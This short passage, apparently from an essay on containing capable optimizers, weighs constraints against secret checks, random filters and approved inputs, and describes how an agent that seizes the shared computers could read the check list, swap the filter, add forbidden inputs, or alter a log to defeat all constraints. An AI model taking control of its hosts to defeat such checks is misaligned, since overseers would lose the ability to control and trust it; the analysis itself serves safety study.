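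Whether adding constraints works depends most directly on the optimizer's skill, which people have to estimate again for every new system. Secret checks, random filters and approved inputs depend more on what the optimizer can access. Engineers can inspect and enforce limits on access without knowing how well a system searches, so these remedies are more promising against a much more capable optimizer. But they may all run on the same computers. An agent that gains control of those computers could read the list of cases to check, replace the filter and add forbidden inputs, just as altering one log defeated all 20 constraints.
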